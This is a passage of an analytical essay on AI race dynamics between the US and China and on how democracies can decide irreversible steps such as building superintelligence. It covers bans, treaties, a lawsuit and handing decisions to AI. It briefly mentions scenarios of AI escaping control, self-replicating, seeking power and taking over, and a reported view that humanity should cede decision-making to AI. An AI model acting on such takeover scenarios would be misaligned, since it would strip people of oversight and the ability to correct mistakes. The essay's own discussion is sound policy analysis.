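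Mutual racing is also stable, because a country whose rival has accelerated gets −10 if it accelerates too and −40 if it doesn't. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, uses nuclear weapons to illustrate how the two games differ. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that arms alone can take what it wants from the other. Using them is closer to a stag hunt, since each side prefers peace as long as it expects the other to keep it.

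Abraham and colleagues' table also contains Tan's result. In the right-hand column, where the rival accelerates, acceleration is better by 30 whether the danger is set at 20 or 60, so the size of the danger cancels out. It matters only in the left-hand column, where the rival is careful. The two models differ in what each country can take for granted. Tan, who draws this distinction himself, assumes that the race is under way and the rival will deploy if given the chance. Abraham and colleagues consider a choice that both countries still have, in which the added danger exists only if someone accelerates.

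Both assumptions could be true at different times. Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round and ordinary AI earns money in the meantime. Restraint is easier to keep up while AGI seems far away. In the example with a danger of 20 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, restraint lasts if careful development earns at least 1.1 more per round than cheating. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 10 more. That condition is hard to meet because faster companies usually earn more. Forecasters now expect AI to take over its own research as early as 2027, so countries that hope to agree on restraint have good reason to do it soon.

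### Waiting with a rival

The government in the earlier example could deploy an AI system at once, which was worth 30, or wait a period and learn whether it was safe, which was worth 81. That government had no rival. Suppose now that a rival deploys first with probability *r* if the government waits. The government then gets none of the benefit but still faces a 10% chance of losing 600, which is worth −60. The value of waiting becomes

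(1 − *r*) × 81 + *r* × (−60) = 81 − 141*r*

Waiting is better than deploying at once if this exceeds 30, which requires *r* to be below about 36%. The limit falls to 21% if waiting has a 50% chance of revealing the truth, and to 8% if the chance is 20%. A government that doubts it will learn much by waiting therefore needs to be fairly sure of its rival before it waits.

The size of the possible harm changes the limit too:

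| Possible harm | Deploy at once | Wait, if the rival is certain to deploy | Waiting is better if the rival's chance of deploying is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | −30 | 19% |
| 600 | 30 | −60 | 36% |
| 6,000 | −510 | −600 | 87% |

When the rival is certain to deploy, as in Tan's case, deploying at once is better by 90, the average benefit of a good system, however large the harm. But if there is any real chance that the rival will wait, a larger harm is a stronger reason for the government to wait too. At a harm of 6,000, it should wait even if it thinks the rival is 80% likely to deploy. So Tan's claim that a greater danger never slows the race is true only when each side is certain that the other will deploy. A serious accident might still persuade less certain governments to wait.

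The calculation also assumes that deploying first stops the rival from deploying. If it doesn't, and the rival's system carries its own 10% risk, deploying at once is worth 30 − 60*r*, ignoring the small chance that both systems fail. Waiting is then better up to a limit of about 63%. A democracy that deploys first is still exposed to an accident with its rival's system unless it can make the rival stop, which requires either an agreement or the kind of dominance that Caplan thought dangerous in anybody's hands.

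Tan suggests guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits instead, which would give countries less reason to hurry. In the example where a catastrophe causes a loss of 600, the loser would have to receive about 47% of the system's value for the race to slow to the pace that is best for both countries together. Aschenbrenner would also share the benefits, but only after America was certain to win. By Tan's reasoning, the offer must come earlier, while it can still affect the other side's decision. Rivals would have to believe that a winner with overwhelming power would keep its promise, and it is hard to see what would make it do so.

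### What America and China have said to each other

Situational Awareness calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because any country could secretly break out of it and win. But after a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A working channel could help the two countries in the way a confidential reporting system helped airlines after the TWA crash in Virginia. It would be most useful where Rice's criticism of China is right and officials there would otherwise hide a failure.

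Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details, and that the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). In November 2024, both governments did publish a narrower statement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

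An unwritten promise is easy to deny and inspectors can't verify it, but each side may still learn something from it about *r*, the chance that the other will go ahead regardless. Chinese officials have described the danger in terms similar to Yudkowsky's. In a 2024 safety framework, a Chinese standards committee warned that AI might one day replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. China and the United States have both kept building more capable models, so such statements are weak evidence of what either would do near the end of a race. They are still a reason not to treat a Chinese decision to race as certain, which is the assumption that makes Tan's result so bleak.

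Abraham and colleagues insist that restraint needs verification, and they mention the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example of rivals limiting a shared danger. The convention is weak evidence that rivals can trust each other, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Popper did not discuss one benefit of openness that matters here, which is that a country with a free press and independent courts finds it harder to cheat on a treaty for long, so its rivals have more reason to believe its promises.

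But a closed society can keep an agreement if others can check that it does. Under a 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk for years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Soviet Union, still a one-party state when it signed, destroyed more than 1,800 missiles. Checking what a data centre is being used to train is harder than counting missiles as they leave a factory, though the centres are large, use enormous amounts of electricity and depend on chips that only a few companies can make.

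## How can a democracy decide on a step it cannot take back?

Treaties and inspectors could give a country time to choose, but in a democracy a majority of voters or their representatives would usually still have to make the choice. A majority can fairly impose a tax on people who voted against it, because those opponents can try to repeal it after the next election. It is less obvious what entitles a majority to build a superintelligence, or to give an AI system powers that nobody can take back, if the people who voted no will never get a chance to reverse the decision.

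### Why the losers obey

West Germans argued about this question in the 1970s and 1980s, over nuclear power stations and American missiles. The protests led the political sociologist Claus Offe, a founding member of the Green party, to take it up. According to *Claus Offe (1940–2025)* (Stein, 2026), the peace and environmental movements doubted that majority rule was enough to justify decisions whose burdens lay far in the future.

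Guggenberger and Offe (1983), in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, argued that modern democracies hold together because their majority decisions are "always provisional and revisable". Losers can accept a decision if it harms them less than the collapse of civil peace would. In their view, a majority that irreversibly damages the foundations of a minority's life removes that reason to obey, so nobody may "change the world" with 51 per cent of the vote.

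They had in mind the people around Wyhl, on the upper Rhine, who feared that a planned reactor would turn their countryside into another Ruhr. They also mentioned the new missiles, which would cut the warning time before a nuclear attack from about fifteen minutes to six. The West German parliament approved the missiles four days before the essay appeared.

In *The Limits of Legitimation*, Vobruba (2006) draws on Offe's work to hypothesise that the more clearly an outvoted minority can expect a decision to be reversible, the more likely it is to accept the decision, since it may one day be the majority. Vobruba adds, following the sociologist Georg Simmel, that people who obey only because they cannot leave have submitted to the majority without recognising its right to decide.

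A parliament can repeal almost any law, but repeal may not undo the law's effects. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, therefore distinguishes decisions that people can revise from decisions whose consequences they can reverse. His standard example is nuclear waste. The opponents of nuclear power eventually won in Germany, which closed its last reactors in April 2023, but their descendants will have to look after the waste for thousands of years.

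Superintelligence could be a more extreme case of the same thing. Congress could repeal the law that allowed a company to build it, but that might not stop a system already out of control. The outvoted minority could not escape it by moving abroad either. They would lose both the chance to reverse the decision in a later vote and the option to leave, which are the two things that make obeying a majority tolerable.

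### Many accepted decisions are irreversible

Offe's argument seems to rule out too much. Democracies go to war, flood valleys for reservoirs and demolish old city centres, and most people who opposed these decisions still accept the government's right to make them. Leaders sometimes even promote a decision as permanent. Andrae notes that in 2012 the president of the European Central Bank called the euro irreversible.

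People are also bad at predicting what will prove irreversible. Nobody built the Wyhl reactor, and the United States withdrew the missiles under the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union. But the protesters most feared a nuclear war before then, which withdrawing the missiles would not have reversed.

A weaker condition explains why people accept a reservoir. The constitutional lawyer Ulrich Scheuner, in *Das Mehrheitsprinzip in der Demokratie*, held that a majority decision binds a minority only if the minority can expect to govern in future. On this view, the losers need not be able to undo the decision. People who opposed a reservoir cannot get the valley back, but they can win the next election and refuse the next reservoir. An unrecoverable mistake would take away that chance. Offe's principle is convincing in this narrower form: a majority may take irreversible steps, but it has no right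 to end the losers' chance of ever winning.

The jurist Reinhold Zippelius (1987) rejected the broader version in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, replying that questions of survival need a binding procedure more than any others because people might fight a civil war over them. If the majority does not decide them, somebody who claims to know better will. Guggenberger and Offe had also made the exception depend on whether a minority believes that its basic interests are at stake. In a dispute over AI, both sides could claim this, since one side fears extinction and the other includes people with diseases that AI might learn to cure. A rule that lets anyone who feels threatened block a decision would let one side block a decision to build the system and the other block a decision not to build it.

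This is a strong objection, but Zippelius also limited majority rule. He based it on the equal moral standing of every citizen, so he held that no majority may abolish anyone's continuing right to take part. The German constitution protects this principle even from amendment. Popper made the same exception for a vote to establish a dictatorship. By this reasoning, no majority, however large, could permanently hand government to an AI system.

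Zippelius's limit is harder to apply to a superintelligence that has, say, a 5% chance of escaping control, because a majority that built it would be risking everyone's right to take part without intending to abolish that right. Still, people who want the system and lose the vote can ask for another vote next year, whereas people who oppose it and lose may not be able to. That is a good reason to require more agreement for building than for waiting, provided that waiting leaves the choice open.

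### Should experts decide?

When a mistake would be catastrophic and few people understand the subject, it is tempting to let those few decide. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this guardianship, meaning rule by a qualified few who do not answer to the public. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he called nuclear strategy the case where guardianship was most tempting, and he admitted that Americans had in effect already adopted it. A small group of officials had made the main decisions about the weapons, and most citizens had neither the knowledge nor the opportunity to influence them.

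Dahl replied that guardians would need more than technical knowledge. They would also need to understand what is right and want to do it even when it was against their own interests. Physicists and military planners have no special training in either.

Suppose experts agree that one policy will certainly kill a million people, while another has a 1% chance of killing a hundred million. The expected number of deaths is the same. The choice depends on how people feel about taking a small risk of a much larger disaster, and experts have no more authority on that question than anyone else.

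Dahl did not want voters to settle every technical detail. He distinguished delegating a decision, which lets people take it back, from giving up control over it altogether. To help the public judge difficult questions, he proposed that citizens chosen by lot study them with expert advice. In a later book he suggested a group of about a thousand, who would spend perhaps a year on one issue.

Dahl's argument shows that experts have no special right to decide, but it does not show that voters will decide well. It also does not help a president who has only minutes to respond to a missile warning. Developing an AI system takes months or years, so there is less excuse for leaving the public out. Dahl's argument also applies to company executives, who now make most of the important decisions about AI. Voters did not choose them and cannot dismiss them.

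### A vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom raises the possibility that some technologies would require much stronger control than any democracy now exercises. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for those with mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, but they cannot put any ball back once they have drawn it.

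Nuclear weapons are a near miss because the uranium or plutonium they require is difficult to obtain. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Even if only one person in a million had wanted to destroy a city, that would have been thousands of people.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop crimes before they happen, no global authority can stop a determined country, and people have such varied motives that somebody will want to cause destruction. Leaving this condition might require both extremely effective preventive policing and global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon",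 in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects a threat.

Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to develop the powers of a panopticon, and he warns that those powers could also support a tyranny. Critics often overstate his claim by treating the panopticon as his recommendation.

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok objects that a state with these powers would not necessarily use them to prevent disasters. He points out that economists have long known farm subsidies are wasteful, but nearly every country has them because they benefit a small, well-organised group. A world government would also have no foreign competitors, so it could stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics, and might even create one to keep its position. Tabarrok would rather leave decisions about technology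 to many separate people, so that one person's mistake does not commit everyone to it.

Tabarrok is right about the incentives, but dispersed decisions offer little protection against a weapon that only one person has to use. He answers that vaccines or protective equipment might make mass surveillance unnecessary. That is possible, but even if people discovered a weapon and its antidote on the same day, they might not be able to distribute the antidote in time.

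Tabarrok could also argue from Bostrom's own definition of "devastation", which is anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade. Such an event would be the worst in history, but the survivors could probably still learn from it. A permanent global police state could be an unrecoverable mistake, so global policing could do more lasting damage than some of the disasters it was meant to prevent. Caplan thought lasting totalitarianism much more likely under a single world government. If he is right, global policing is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger risk of equally permanent disasters.

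### Whose catastrophe counts?

The people who define existential risks also influence what governments do about them. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the study of existential risk for relying on the values of a small and unusual group, many of them based at elite universities and funded by very rich donors. Bostrom's influential definition counts lost potential as well as extinction, so it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years but never made another major technological advance.

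The definition matters for AI. Most voters might see a permanent ban on superintelligence as protection, but someone who accepts this view of humanity's potential could see the ban itself as the catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that attempts to prevent a disaster will do more harm than good. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly and let a much wider public judge which risks are worth taking.

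Cremer and Kemp's evidence about public opinion is limited. It includes a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men, which shows only that this group was unusual. They also accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct. Their argument is most convincing about value judgements, such as how much human progress matters compared with safety. A vote cannot settle factual questions, such as whether an AI system can escape control. It helps to define the worst outcome as the loss of people's ability to correct mistakes, because that loss would harm people with very different hopes for the future.

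### Rules for irreversible steps

Suppose people must choose between taking a step at once and never taking it. If it brings a gain *B* when it is safe and a loss *L* when it is not, they should take it only if the probability that it is safe is greater than

*L* / (*L* + *B*)

With the gain of 100 and loss of 600 used earlier, they would have to be at least 86% sure. If the loss were 6,000, they would have to be more than 98% sure. They would have to be only 38% sure if they could undo the harm for a total loss of 60.

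A supermajority, such as two thirds of a legislature, does not measure this kind of certainty. All 100 members of the US Senate could believe that a system was 90% likely to be safe, and vote for it unanimously, when the possible loss called for 98%. Supermajorities are still useful because they stop a narrow and perhaps temporary majority from acting alone. Four kinds of rule could slow an irreversible step or limit emergency powers, and they differ most in what happens when lawmakers cannot agree:

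| Rule | Result if lawmakers cannot agree | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority to go ahead | Nobody takes the step | Describe it as an ordinary decision |
| Approval at each stage | Development stops at the last approved stage | Spend so much that stopping seems unthinkable |
| Expiry date on emergency powers | The powers end | Renew them as a matter of routine |
| Ban until lawmakers lift it | The ban continues | Move the work to another country |

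The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Presidents avoid this requirement by making most international agreements in other forms. A government could likewise avoid a supermajority vote on a dangerous AI system by introducing it as a software upgrade.

According to Stein, Offe favoured moratoria and compulsory repeat decisions because they would make people consider the distant effects of their actions. Sweden requires a repeat decision to change its constitution. Parliament must pass the same text twice, with a general election in between, so the losers of the first vote get a second chance before the change takes effect. But if a decision about AI followed this rule and the election were two years away, the second vote may concern a very different technology. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months.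 At that pace, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years.

Approval in stages would resemble a drug trial or Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable speed limit. It fails if the early stages create commitments that make stopping too difficult. In 1964 a new British government wanted to cancel the supersonic airliner Concorde but found that its predecessor had signed a treaty with France that had no withdrawal clause.

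Expiry dates have a mixed record. American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. When Congress voted in 2019 to end an emergency over the Mexican border, President Trump vetoed the resolution. But an expiry date does force someone to act if a power is to continue. Congress originally granted a surveillance power in the 2001 Patriot Act for about four years, kept it for more than eighteen, and let it lapse in 2020.

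### Is a ban as reversible as it looks?

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development. Sanders said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his office, that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", rather than "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

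The pause under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would last until a new federal regulator was running and had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's summary of the Act defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that this definition is so broad it would cover systems people already use. The same article reports that Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

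Congress has not passed the bill. On the day it was announced, Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that it was unclear how much support it would have. Axios also noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, had found common ground in opposing data centres, so opposition to AI no longer follows party lines.

Congress could repeal the "permanent" ban like any other law, but repeal normally requires a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. If Congress passed a ban during a scare, 41 senators could keep it in force long after most people had changed their minds. The condition for ending the pause would also allow opponents of AI to prolong it by refusing to fund the regulator.

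Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on new data centres in March, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reports that it would last until Congress passed another law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". The pause could therefore become permanent by default, as Bostrom feared. If it had an expiry date, its supporters would have to persuade Congress again to extend it.

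Even bans that look permanent sometimes end. The United States put its prohibition of alcohol in the Constitution, which made it exceptionally hard to lift. In 1930 one of its authors joked that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Americans repealed it three years later. Biologists themselves ended a much shorter pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They stopped the experiments in 1974, and at a 1975 meeting in California they agreed on safety conditions for resuming them.

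Bans can also become harder to reverse over time. Germany's parliament could legalise nuclear power again, but operators have been dismantling the closed reactors and many of the staff have left. An AI ban would probably do less damage of this kind, because researchers elsewhere could continue the work and published methods would remain available. But work elsewhere also creates a worse risk. If a foreign government built superintelligence during the ban and used it to impose lock-in, Americans could still repeal their law, but that would not undo the lock-in.

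For this reason the bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban. Some industry leaders have supported slowing down on similar terms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow development if other countries did the same. Both statements appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

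A ban is therefore more reversible than an uncontrolled superintelligence, but how much more depends on what other countries do while it lasts.

### Asking a court to stop it

On 12 November 2026, without waiting for Congress to act, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Such warnings include a 2023 statement, signed by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

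Asking a judge to make such a large decision has some democratic basis, because the judge would be applying a law that elected legislators passed. Higher courts could overturn the ruling and legislators could change the law, so a court order is easier to correct than a company's decision to build a system nobody can control. The main weakness is that legislators wrote these laws to protect customers and competitors from dishonest firms. A trial about business practices is a poor way to decide how much risk the whole world should take, and people outside California would have no say in it.

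### Handing decisions to AI

People can start giving decisions to AI without a vote. In November 2026, AI industry leaders argued in public about how far this should go. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

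Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

All three companies publicly support human control. Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but Dahl's question of whether people can take a decision back is more useful. A passenger can stop using a self-driving car, but a city that has let AI assess every welfare claim for fifteen years may have no staff left who know how to assess one. Each office that adopted the system might have made a small, sensible and apparently reversible choice, and voters might never have had a chance to consider the combined result.

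People can lose the ability to take back a task long before AI is superintelligent. In 2013 American aviation regulators urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because too much reliance on automatic systems could weaken their skills. Governments could require similar practice in offices that use AI, so that some people still know how to make the decisions if a later majority wants people to make them again.
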